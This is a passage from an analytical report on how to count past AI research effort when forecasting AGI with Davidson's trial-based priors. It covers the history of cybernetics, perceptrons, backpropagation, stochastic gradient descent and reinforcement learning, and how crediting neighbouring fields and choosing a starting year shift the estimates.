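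A purpose count of cybernetics gives about 60, which is therefore no larger than the stock of 90 that the steady-growth assumption already implies. The broad counts of 220 to 435 are roughly two to five times that stock. Raising the stock from 90 to 300, for example, would remove about 120 of the 671 failed trials between 1956 and 2020, because the field would have grown by a smaller factor.

### Soviet cybernetics

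Soviet publications denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but after Stalin's death in 1953 a group of mathematicians and military engineers won official acceptance for it. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under the engineer and admiral Axel Berg. By 1962 Kiev had a large Institute of Cybernetics under the mathematician Viktor Glushkov. One of his main ambitions was a national computer network for running the planned economy. In the Soviet Union the word "cybernetics" now covered computer design, automatic control, economic planning and parts of biology and linguistics, as well as machine intelligence.

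Applied literally, the label rule counts none of this work, because it was not called artificial intelligence. A forecaster could argue that "cybernetics" was the local name for the same subject, since a programmer in Kiev in 1965 who wrote software to prove theorems was doing what an American would have called AI. But counting everything called cybernetics would also include the people at the same institutes who designed factory controls and planning systems.

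The purpose rule would keep the theorem prover and drop most of the others, but applying it requires a breakdown of each institute's work by project. Total staff numbers don't give that breakdown, and they also include technicians, administrators and people building computers for ordinary use.

A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on the breakdown. Suppose one institute employed 1,000 researchers for 18 years from 1962, and 5% of them worked on machine intelligence. The literal label rule gives zero researcher-years, the translated label rule gives 18,000, and the purpose rule gives at most 900. A field that began with 90 researcher-years in 1956 and grew by 11% a year would have reached only about 1,100 by 1980. Depending on the rule, a single institute could therefore count for more than the whole AI field of the time or for nothing.

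This work has a limited effect on the forecast because it came after 1956, so it adds to the later total but not the starting one. The same hypothetical field would have reached about 70,000 researcher-years by 2020, and adding 18,000 creates only about 23 more trials. The 210 extra researcher-years of Western cybernetics in the earlier example have about five times as much effect, in the opposite direction.

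### Other starting years

A forecaster who thinks the cyberneticians were already attempting AGI may prefer to start the count before 1956 instead of treating their work as a stock of research that already existed that year. Davidson's test for a starting year is that failure before it should reveal very little about the chance of success after it. He considers 1956 the natural choice but also calculates the probability of AGI by 2036 for four other starting years, counting each calendar year as one trial.

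| Starting year | Reason for choosing it | Failed trials by end of 2020 | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 20 | 19% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth meeting | 64 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 75 | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 370 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
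| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 7,020 | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The starting year determines the number of failed trials. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 1945 lowers the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.1%. Starting in 1943, with the McCulloch and Pitts paper, also gives 4.1%. The starting year matters more when the first-trial probability is higher. At 1/50, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate from 12% to 19%.

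Choosing 2000 assumes that AGI had no real chance before computers were powerful enough, so the failures of the 1960s and 1970s carry almost no information. Davidson gives this view some weight, putting 15% on 2000, 85% on 1956, and none on any earlier year in his overall estimate. The argument is stronger for cybernetics, because a few dozen people, most of them working part time and with hardly any access to computers, had very little chance of building AGI. Their failure is weak evidence about later researchers' chances.

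An early start has a larger effect when trials are 1% rises in cumulative effort, because a small field can multiply many times over in a few years. Suppose that 10 researcher-years existed by 1943 and 300 by 1956. A forecaster who starts the count in 1943 adds about 340 failed trials for that thirtyfold growth, while one who starts in 1956 and treats the 300 as the starting total adds none. Both count the cyberneticians as AI researchers, but the earlier start lowers Davidson's 8% estimate for this kind of trial to about 7.2%, and the later start raises it to about 8.5%.

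The very low figures for 5000 BC come from treating a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the present. Davidson thinks this is a mistake because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so the chance of building AGI in any given year must have been lower too. He corrects for it by giving each year a weight and setting the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 at one. He tries three kinds of weight:

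- World population in each year, on the reasoning that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then contain 168 trials.
- Percentage growth of the world economy, which gives 220 trials.
- Percentage growth of French output per person, a stand-in for technological progress in leading countries, which gives 139 trials. He chose France because it has usable records and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

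He considers economic growth a better indicator of progress than population, and French output per person better still, but the measurements become less certain in the same order. The choice matters little because the three results are similar. Almost seven thousand years of history count as one or two centuries of modern research, and the estimate at 1/300 is between 2.7% and 3.1% instead of 0.22%. Under Laplace's rule, which starts from one half, the same correction lowers the estimate from 20% to between 5% and 7%.

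In the working formula, G and the number of failures appear only as a sum, so adding 139 failures before 1956 has the same effect as keeping 1956 and lowering the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/439. A forecaster who wants to account for the long history of automation can make the adjustment in either place, but making it in both would count that history twice. The adjustment may also be unwarranted, because Davidson's 1/300 is an estimate for the first year of a serious research effort, which fits 1956 reasonably well and 1943 less well. Starting in 1650 or 5000 BC would require a new first-trial probability, presumably a much lower one.

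## Neural-network research while symbolic AI led the field

When the Dartmouth meeting gave artificial intelligence its name, people who studied networks of artificial neurons and people who wrote reasoning programs belonged to the same loose community. The two groups had largely separated by the mid-1960s, and for the next twenty years "AI" usually meant symbolic AI. Neural-network researchers continued their work under other names, and their methods now underlie the leading AI systems. The label rule and the ancestry rule therefore count largely different people from 1956 to 1990.

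### What a perceptron computes

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958. His group then built the Mark 1, a machine with 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected each association unit to at most 40 sensors. Each response unit worked much like the 1943 neuron, except that it multiplied each signal from the association units by an adjustable weight before comparing the total with its threshold.

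Rosenblatt trained the machine by showing it examples and adjusting the weights by a fixed rule whenever its answer was wrong. In 1960 he proved that if any setting of the weights would sort all the examples correctly, this rule would find one in a finite number of steps. The same year Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford published another rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the desired output and the weighted total. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built Minos, a machine with 6,600 adjustable weights.

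Rosenblatt's proof applies only when a suitable setting of the weights exists, and for some tasks none does. Suppose a response unit receives two inputs directly, each either 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and must fall short of the threshold, so t is positive. When only one input is 1, the unit must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least t. Their sum is then at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

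Adding one association unit that responds only when both inputs are on solves the exclusive-or problem. If the two original weights and the threshold are all 1 and the new unit's weight is −2, the total is 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are.

### What the 1969 proof showed

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that this kind of repair does not scale. To tell whether an odd number of points in an image are switched on, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that is connected to all the points. The Mark 1 could not have done this for its whole image, because each of its association units received signals from at most 40 of the 400 sensors. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if the number of points connected to each association unit stays fixed as the image grows.

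These proofs cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. A network with more layers can solve the odd-number problem by comparing points in pairs, then comparing the results in pairs, and so on. But the training rules of 1960 adjusted only one layer, so such a network was hard to train. Minsky and Papert had no proof about networks with several adjustable layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they conceded that someone might yet find a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

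### How neural networks lost the AI label

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran 1991), which draws on interviews with participants, found that two of the three main American groups had already left the field by 1969. Many short histories instead say that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, published that year, ended neural-network research. Funding for Minos ran out in 1966, and its builders turned to robotics within symbolic AI. Widrow was applying his training rule to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, including one called Tobermory that he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident in 1971. Many of the book's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s, however, so they may have done some of their harm before it was published.

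Symbolic AI also had much more money than neural-network research. Rosenblatt relied on the Office of Naval Research, where an official remembered funds of $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or millions, and it concentrated its AI money on symbolic research at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford.

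Olazaran quotes a 1982 study in which James Fleck says that ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding for ten years from 1964. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, cite the same page of Fleck for a different claim, that the leading symbolic researchers received 75% of the AI money from ARPA and the Air Force. The passage Olazaran quotes supports only his version. Neither percentage shows how much money went to neural networks.

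Editors and conference organisers also helped decide what counted as AI. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main collection of early AI papers, because they found progress in that area "barely discernible". By 1973 the organisers of the international AI conference were refusing papers on pattern recognition, the subject closest to neural networks.

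Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, uses "official history" to mean the belief that Minsky and Papert had shown the whole neural-network approach to be hopeless. Olazaran attributes this belief to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. Papert (1988) compared the usual account of the episode to a fairy tale and complained that AI researchers had used *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

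The dates support Olazaran's case against the simple story. His explanation is harder to assess, because the machines were also performing badly. In one test, the SRI group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes, Minos was still making about five errors per pass, and the test stopped when the projector broke. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

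Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so his history cannot test whether it settled this one. Someone using the label rule needs only his narrower, well-supported finding that symbolic researchers had a large say in which work was called AI. A count of work labeled AI in the 1970s therefore reflects their decisions.

### Where the work continued

Olazaran names a dozen people who kept working on neural networks or related subjects in the 1970s and says the list is incomplete. Most of them moved away from AI towards neuroscience and psychology. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, developed theories of how brains learn. In 1976 he published networks that sort their inputs into categories without being given the right answers. He later recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert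 during his time at MIT.

In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen worked on memories that retrieve a whole pattern from a part of it. In 1982 he published a method for getting a network to arrange similar inputs close together. The method was inspired by a model of how nerve connections form between sheets of cells.

Two of the cases are Japanese. Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer, published a method in 1967 for training pattern classifiers through many small corrections. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the broadcaster NHK's laboratories, modelled his networks on the visual system. His 1980 neocognitron is an ancestor of the networks that transformed image recognition after 2012.

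Paul Werbos's work was even further from AI. His 1974 Harvard thesis showed how to calculate the effect of each quantity in a long chain of computations on the final error, and he presented this as a tool for forecasting in the behavioural sciences. The method, now called backpropagation, has roots in control theory.

A count of work labelled AI in the 1970s would probably miss all five. The purpose rule would also miss most of them, since they were mainly trying to explain brains, recognise patterns or improve forecasts. Fukushima and Werbos qualify most clearly under the ancestry rule, because today's systems use close relatives of their methods. Grossberg's and Kohonen's networks have had less influence on the leading systems, so a strict ancestry count would give them only partial credit, even though they worked on neural networks.

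The label also varied by country. In his 1973 report on AI for the British Science Research Council, Sir James Lighthill treated computer-based research on the nervous system as one of the field's three main parts. He thought this work should stay close to psychology and neurobiology. A count based on his categories would include some researchers whom American usage left out.

### The revival

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several adjustable layers. The method compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. One of their small networks learned the two-input problem described above after seeing each of the four cases 558 times. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that success on small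 problems did not show that the method would work on large ones, but this time their criticism did not drive researchers away from neural networks.

Physicists had already begun to enter the field. The American Institute of Physics held a meeting on neural networks in 1985 with 60 participants and another in 1986 with 160. Widrow had to introduce himself at the second because nobody recognised him. In 1987 about 1,500 people attended a neural-network conference in San Diego.

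Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT tried to measure this growth in *The emergence of a new technology* (1989). According to Olazaran, they analysed 2,740 abstracts published between 1969 and 1988 and estimated that the community had grown from 200 people to 1,200. They put the growth rate between 1986 and 1988 at 60% a year, but a sixfold rise at that rate takes nearly four years, so either the growth began earlier or the rate is too low. In a later survey of 700 neural-network researchers, they found that 75% had entered the field between 1984 and 1990. Of the respondents, 34% were electrical engineers, 19% were physical scientists and 18% were computer scientists.

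The societies grew even faster. The International Neural Network Society had 1,200 members at the end of 1987 and 3,500 by 1989. In a 2014 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Jonah Sinick and a co-author reported that the society had "more than 2,000 members" and the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had "more than 1,000".

Society membership is at best a rough guide to research effort. The comparison does not show that neural-network researchers outnumbered everyone else in AI by two to one, because it omits other bodies to which many AI researchers belonged, such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The neural-network society's membership also seems to have fallen by as much as 40% during a quarter-century when neural-network research expanded enormously.

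### What citations show about the two camps

Cardon and colleagues compared symbolic and neural-network research using Web of Science, a large database of academic publications. In February 2018 they collected 65,522 papers on symbolic topics by searching for terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", a programming language. They found another 106,278 papers on neural networks, which they called connectionist research, using terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" and "deep learning". These totals are of little use for studying the period before 1990 because they include all matching papers in the database up to 2018.

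The study also mapped the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 papers that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors whom the same papers cited. An algorithm found two clusters among them. One contained Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and the other contained Rumelhart, Hinton and the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun. This matches the division that Olazaran described from interviews.

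Cardon and colleagues compared the two approaches by dividing the number of cited connectionist publications by the number of cited symbolic ones. Connectionist work was ahead during early cybernetics. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

This is good evidence about which camp had more influence and when, but weaker evidence about how many people were in each. The search terms also make the symbolic camp look relatively larger in the years when neural-network research went by other names. The connectionist list does not include "neural network" on its own, "associative memory" or "pattern recognition", so it would miss much of what Grossberg and Kohonen wrote. The symbolic list includes "minimax", which is also a common term in statistics.

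### What each rule leaves of the effort from 1956 to 1990

A forecaster has to estimate the total effort from partial counts. Olazaran names nine people in Rosenblatt's group and ten at SRI. If all of them worked full time for six years and Widrow's group was about as large, the three groups contributed roughly 170 researcher-years. Doubling this to allow for smaller groups gives about 350 by 1969. Minsky once claimed that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by then, which would imply far more effort, but he was describing how thoroughly his own book had stopped them.

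The estimates use an assumed average of 100 people working on neural networks from 1970 to 1985, which fits a community that reached 200 by 1986. The assumed number is 200 for 1986, 500 for 1987 and 1,200 for each year from 1988 to 1990. The low figures in the table assume that people after 1969 gave half their time to the subject, and the high figures assume all of it. As a check, the 2,740 abstracts imply about 2,700 researcher-years by 1988 if each paper took one researcher-year, which is within the estimated range of 1,750 to 3,500 for 1970 to 1988.

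Sinick reports that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995. If the number of people doing work called AI grew from ten in 1956 to 100 in 1965, then doubled every five years, it reached 3,200 by 1990.

| Period | Neural-network research (researcher-years) | Work called AI (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1969 | 350 | 1,000 |
| 1970–1985 | 800–1,600 | 11,000 |
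| 1986–1990 | 2,150–4,300 | 12,400 |
| Total | 3,300–6,250 | 24,400 |

The figure of 100 people in 1965 is a guess, and halving it would halve the AI total. Spending gives some support for 100 rather than 50. The trade paper *EE Times* reported in 1988 that DARPA had put $500 million into AI over ten years. At $100,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for 5,000 researcher-years. The estimate for the same decade is about 12,000, which covers all countries and funders. The growth rate comes from a publication database that applied modern categories, so its AI papers may include some neural-network research from the 1980s.

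The label rule counts the 24,400 researcher-years of work called AI and excludes nearly all neural-network research. The main exception is the early 1960s, when, as Newell later recalled, everyone attended the same conferences, but this affects only a few hundred researcher-years.

The ancestry rule, by contrast, counts the neural-network research and excludes most of the work on expert systems, logic programming and knowledge representation. It still counts some symbolic work, such as methods for searching through possible moves in a game, which modern game-playing programs combine with neural networks. If a tenth of the symbolic effort qualifies, the ancestry total is between about 5,700 and 8,700 researcher-years, or roughly a quarter to a third of the label total. Only about 2,400 researcher-years appear in both counts.

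Even so, the ancestry total is probably too high. About two-thirds of the neural-network effort falls in the last five years of the period, when most researchers were newcomers and many were applying backpropagation to tasks such as scoring bank loans. Much of that work may have added little to the methods in use today.

Both sets of estimates conflict with the assumption that AI grew by a steady 11% a year from 1956. A field that began with ten people and grew at that rate would have had about 280 in 1988, fewer than a quarter of the neural-network researchers Rappa and Debackere counted that year. The field either started with more people or grew faster.

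If both counts start from the 90 researcher-years that the steady-growth assumption implies for 1956, the label rule gives about 560 trials by the end of 1990 and the ancestry rule gives 420 to 460. Switching from the label rule to the ancestry rule, which counts mostly different people, cuts total researcher-years by two-thirds or more but trials by only about a fifth to a quarter.

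## Statistics, control theory and optimisation

The neural-network researchers of the 1970s worked outside the field called AI, but most of them studied systems that learn. Some of the methods that now train AI systems came from people who had no interest in such systems. Stochastic gradient descent began in statistics. Backpropagation has precursors in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. Reinforcement learning uses a technique from optimisation, the study of how to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. These fields were much bigger than early AI, so counting them as AI research can make the estimate of past effort many times larger.

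### Stochastic gradient descent

Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the dose of a drug that produces a response in half of all animals. Nobody can observe an animal's tolerance directly, and each test shows only whether one animal responded to one dose. The statisticians Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, showed how to find such a dose by changing it a little after every test:

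next dose = current dose + step × (target − result)

The target is 0.5, and the result is 1 if the animal responded and 0 if it did not. The step shrinks from test to test, for example from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. If the first dose is 10 and the animal responds, the second dose is 9.5. If the second animal does not respond, the third dose is 9.75.

Robbins and Monro proved that, under certain conditions, the dose approaches the right value wherever it starts. The steps shrink fast enough that the effects of chance fade, but slowly enough that the dose can still move any distance. They suggested using the method in experiments and in regression (estimating how one quantity depends on another), and did not mention learning machines.

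Training a neural network is a similar problem. The weights take the place of the dose. The unknown quantity is the slope of the network's average error, meaning how much the error would change if a weight rose slightly. The slope is zero where the error is lowest, so the target is zero. Working out the exact slope requires a pass through every training example, but one randomly chosen example gives a noisy estimate, much as one animal gives a noisy estimate of the response rate. The rule becomes:

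new weight = old weight − step × (slope of the error on one example)

In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) call the stochastic gradient method the core strategy for learning from very large datasets, where conventional methods typically perform poorly.

AI researchers applied the method well beyond what Robbins and Monro had proved. The 1951 proof covers a single unknown number and a response rate that crosses its target only once, whereas a network has many weights and its error can have many separate low points. According to Liu's historical essay *backstory of backpropagation*, the rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 was already a version of the method for one layer of weights, but people at the time saw it as an inefficient way to solve a linear equation. In 1967 Amari suggested training all the layers of a deeper network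 this way, and he and a student used the method to train a five-layer network with two adjustable layers. Bottou and colleagues describe speech-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights, and researchers came to accept that the method worked at that size mostly because of experiments.

### Backpropagation

Gradient descent needs a slope for every weight, and backpropagation computes them all in a single pass backwards through the network. Finding each slope separately, by changing one weight slightly and running the network again, would take one extra run per weight. For NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, that would have meant 18,629 extra runs.

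Consider a network with two layers and one weight in each. The input is 2 and the first weight is 3, so the first layer passes on 6. The second weight is 0.5, so the output is 3. The correct answer is 5, and the error is half the squared difference, which is 2. The backward pass then goes as follows:

- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 3 − 5 = −2.
- The slope for the second weight is −2 times the signal it received: −2 × 6 = −12.
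- The slope for the first layer's signal is −2 times the second weight: −2 × 0.5 = −1.
- The slope for the first weight is −1 times the input: −1 × 2 = −2.

Raising either weight would reduce the error, and a small rise in the second would reduce it six times as much.

Control theorists had met the same calculation in a different setting. A rocket's position and speed depend on what they were a moment earlier and on how hard the engine is firing. To find the best flight, an engineer needs to know how a change in thrust at each moment would affect the final result, and can calculate this by working backwards from the end. Moments correspond to a network's layers, and engine settings to its weights. Henry Kelley published such a method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson another in 1961, and Liu writes that control theorists already knew a closely related one in the 1950s. Stuart Dreyfus, who had worked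 on these methods in the early 1960s, made the connection explicit in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (1990), which showed that training a network can be written as a standard control problem, to which the Kelley and Bryson formulas apply.

The early control methods were less general than modern backpropagation. Schmidhuber (2022) notes in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that they passed information back only one stage at a time, with no links that skip stages, and did not save computation when most connections were missing. Seppo Linnainmaa removed both limits in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which studied how rounding errors build up in long computer calculations and did not mention neural networks. In the early 1980s, Werbos, whose 1974 thesis was about forecasting, proposed using the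 method to train neural networks.

Neural-network researchers of the 1960s wanted such a method. Widrow recalled that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". His units and Rosenblatt's were either on or off, so a small change in a weight usually left the output unchanged, and the slope was zero. Rumelhart reached backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule to units whose output changes smoothly. He and his colleagues therefore borrowed little directly from control theory. They rediscovered the method, found a kind of unit that suited it, and showed in experiments that the inner layers of a network could learn something useful.

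### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The mathematics comes from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. Bellman's method starts with the last decision and works backwards. Each situation has a value, which is the most reward obtainable from there onwards:

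value of a situation = the largest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a traveller can turn right for an immediate reward of 7, after which the journey ends, or turn left for no immediate reward and reach a place with a value of 10. If γ is 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is the better choice.

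Bellman's method requires a complete description of what each action leads to and a value for every possible situation. AI researchers found ways to do without both. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the machine estimates the value of each action and corrects the estimate after each attempt. If it had valued turning left at 5, and turning left then led to a place with a value of 10, that attempt would be evidence for a value of 9. With a step of 0.1, the estimate would rise from 5 to 5.4. This is Robbins and Monro's rule applied to Bellman's equation. Later researchers replaced the table of estimates with a neural network trained by backpropagation, so a modern game-playing system may depend on methods borrowed from Bellman, from Robbins and Monro, and from the developers of backpropagation.

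Bellman's work also influenced backpropagation. Schmidhuber's earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), describes the control methods of the early 1960s as applying the chain rule of calculus repeatedly, in the style of dynamic programming.

### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber thinks standard histories give far too much credit to the neural-network researchers of the 1980s. He accepts that deep networks dominate modern AI but considers them closer to cybernetics than to the field named AI in 1956. In his account, deep learning began in 1965 in Soviet Ukraine, where Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa built networks one layer at a time by regression, then removed the units that did not help on separate data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. Schmidhuber also credits Amari and Linnainmaa, and criticises researchers who republished backpropagation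 in the 1980s without citing earlier work.

The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) is closer to the account that Schmidhuber rejects. It describes the 1986 work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as a key advance because it showed that networks with inner layers could learn tasks that are impossible without them. Hinton shared the 2024 prize with the physicist John Hopfield. Schmidhuber, posting as Juergen in the online thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), called the award a "Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He had also objected to an earlier prize for Hinton. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020).

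The two sides agree on most of the dates. The Nobel Committee says that the 1986 authors "reinvented" the method, and it cites both Linnainmaa and Werbos. Rumelhart acknowledged the earlier control work but said that nobody had done much with it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether credit should go to the first publication or to the work that changed what other researchers did. Schmidhuber has an apparent conflict of interest, which he acknowledges, because his history prominently features his own group's work. His evidence about who published first is still strong. The case for the 1986 authors rests on influence. Liu reports that hardly anyone cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's similar discovery only after making their own.

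The dispute shows that the ancestry rule is ambiguous. It could cover only work that influenced today's systems, or any earlier discovery of a method now in use. Linnainmaa's thesis barely qualifies under the first reading, because backpropagation would probably have reached neural networks without it, but it fully qualifies under the second. The choice has little effect on the total, because Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus, Linnainmaa, Werbos and Amari would together add only 60 researcher-years if each had spent ten years on the subject. The total changes substantially only if the estimate includes their whole fields.

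### How large the neighbouring fields are

One way to estimate a field's effort is to add up the membership of its professional societies year by year and multiply by the share of members' time spent on research. The total depends on past membership as well as the current figure. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, an engineering society that covers neural networks, had about 7,000 members in 2014. If membership had been constant for 60 years, the total would be 420,000 researcher-years. If it had grown by 11% a year to reach 7,000, the total would be only about 71,000. With 4.3% growth, Davidson's figure for an ordinary research field, it would be about 170,000.

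Nobody seems to have compiled a membership series for statistics and control theory. As an illustration, suppose the two fields together averaged 20,000 researchers over the 60 years to 2020, for a total of 1.2 million researcher-years. If AI's cumulative total was 90 researcher-years in 1956 and grew by 11% a year, as Davidson assumes, it would have reached about 72,000. Statisticians and control theorists would then account for 94% of the combined total. Even if only half of the 20,000 did research, the two fields would have about eight times as many researcher-years as AI.

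This is an implausible measure of attempts to build AGI. Statisticians designed drug trials, crop experiments and censuses, and control theorists designed autopilots and ran oil refineries. The research that did help AI was a small part of what these fields produced. The September 1951 issue of *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, in which Robbins and Monro published their method, contained 22 other articles and notes, on subjects such as the sign test and the maximum value of kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape.

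Full inclusion also has no obvious stopping point. Schmidhuber traces modern AI to the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676, and calls the method of least squares, published in 1805, the first neural network because the mathematics is the same. The Nobel Committee stresses that Hopfield's network drew on the physics of magnets. A forecaster who counted all such sources would end up including much of mathematics and physics.

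The best argument for a generous count is that Jones's model of research also includes people who search and find nothing. This supports counting more than the six people above, but only those whose work had a fair chance of improving AI technology, and someone designing a census in 1960 had almost no chance of doing so.

### Partial credit at 1% and 10%

Giving the neighbouring fields 1% credit adds 12,000 researcher-years to AI's 72,000, and 10% credit adds 120,000. The neighbouring fields' contribution equals AI's own at about 6% credit. AI's own total is very uncertain, and if it were five times as large, the two would be equal at about 30%.

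The effect on the trial count depends on whether the credit also applies to work done before 1956. The table below shows two cases. In the first, the neighbouring fields have a constant staff of 20,000, and only the 1.2 million researcher-years they have added since 1956 count. In the second, they add the same number but grow steadily at 4.3% a year, which implies about 87,000 researcher-years before 1956, and these count too. The probabilities use Davidson's first-trial probability and assume that every field continues on its present path until 2036.

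| Credit | Researcher-years added since 1956 | Failed trials, later work only | AGI by 2036, later work only | Failed trials, earlier work too | AGI by 2036, earlier work too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 671 | 8.0% | 671 | 8.0% |
| 1% | 12,000 | 687 | 7.4% | 450 | 8.4% |
| 10% | 120,000 | 770 | 4.8% | 314 | 6.8% |
| 100% | 1,200,000 | 960 | 1.8% | 276 | 4.7% |

In the second case, a credit of 1% adds 870 (1% of 87,000) to AI's own starting stock of 90. The combined field therefore grows by a much smaller factor afterwards, which removes a third of the failed trials. The probability rises only from 8.0% to 8.4%, because most of the denominator in the working formula comes from the first-trial probability.

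Giving the neighbouring fields more credit lowers the probability in both cases, mainly because it reduces the number of future trials. If only AI research counts, and it grows at 11% a year, there are 168 trials between 2021 and 2036. If the neighbouring fields count in full, the total is so large and grows so slowly that the same years contain only 40 trials in the first case and 76 in the second. The low probability therefore depends on assuming that an additional statistician contributes as much to AGI as an additional AI researcher.

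The difference in growth rates is probably real. According to the AI Index (2021), AI's share of peer-reviewed publications rose from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019, so the number of AI papers grew about 14% a year faster than the number of scientific papers overall. Some of that growth may come from statisticians who began calling their work machine learning. A forecaster who counts everything labelled AI plus a fraction of statistics would count these people twice.

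### What could justify a fraction

Citations are the most obvious evidence of how much statistical research was useful to AI, and the relevant number is the share of statistics papers that AI researchers ever cite. If they had cited 5,000 out of 500,000, for example, the share would be 1%. The share of references in AI papers that are to statistics journals is less informative. If it were 10%, AI researchers would be reading a fair amount of statistics, but all of those references could be to a few hundred papers. The share of statistics papers cited can also mislead, since researchers stop citing a method once it is in every textbook, and Linnainmaa's thesis shows that citations can come decades late.

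A forecaster could instead credit researchers who publish in both fields in proportion to their AI papers. This measures people's time, which is what a researcher-year is supposed to count. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the overlap. When they wrote their review, Bottou worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and the other two worked in university departments of industrial engineering. But the method gives no credit for work that AI researchers borrowed from people who did not write about AI, such as Robbins and Monro in 1951.

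The share of methods that AI researchers reuse comes closest to the meaning of the ancestry rule. The 1951 journal issue gives a crude upper limit of about 4%, since one of its 23 articles and notes describes a method now central to AI. This report examines the issue only because it contains that paper, so an average issue would presumably score lower. But some of the other 22 may have helped statisticians develop methods that AI researchers later used. A figure nearer 1% than 10% seems reasonable for statistics as a whole, though the evidence is thin.

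Whatever the measure, the fraction has probably risen over time, as more statisticians and control theorists have worked on learning systems. This matters for the second case in the table. A credit of 10% throughout gives 314 failed trials, but a credit of 0.1% before 1956 and 10% afterwards gives about 700. The assumed overlap in the early years, when there is least evidence about it, therefore has a larger effect than the total number of researcher-years.

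### Borrowed theory as a separate input

Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) suggest a way to avoid choosing what fraction of these fields to count as AI research. They list funding, quality-adjusted researcher-years and computing power as the inputs that matter for AI progress. A footnote adds theoretical progress from other fields, such as methods from statistics, but they do not say how to measure it.

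The idea fits the way theory spreads. Once Robbins and Monro had published, every AI researcher could use their method for nothing, and a thousand more statisticians working on crop trials would not have made it any more useful. Borrowed theory is therefore more like a tool that makes AI researchers more productive than like additional staff. One way to express this is to add a term to Jones's equation:

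dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ · S^σ

L now includes only AI researchers. S is the stock of useful theory from outside AI, and σ (sigma) measures how much that theory helps AI research. Each researcher-year counts for more when there is more theory to draw on.

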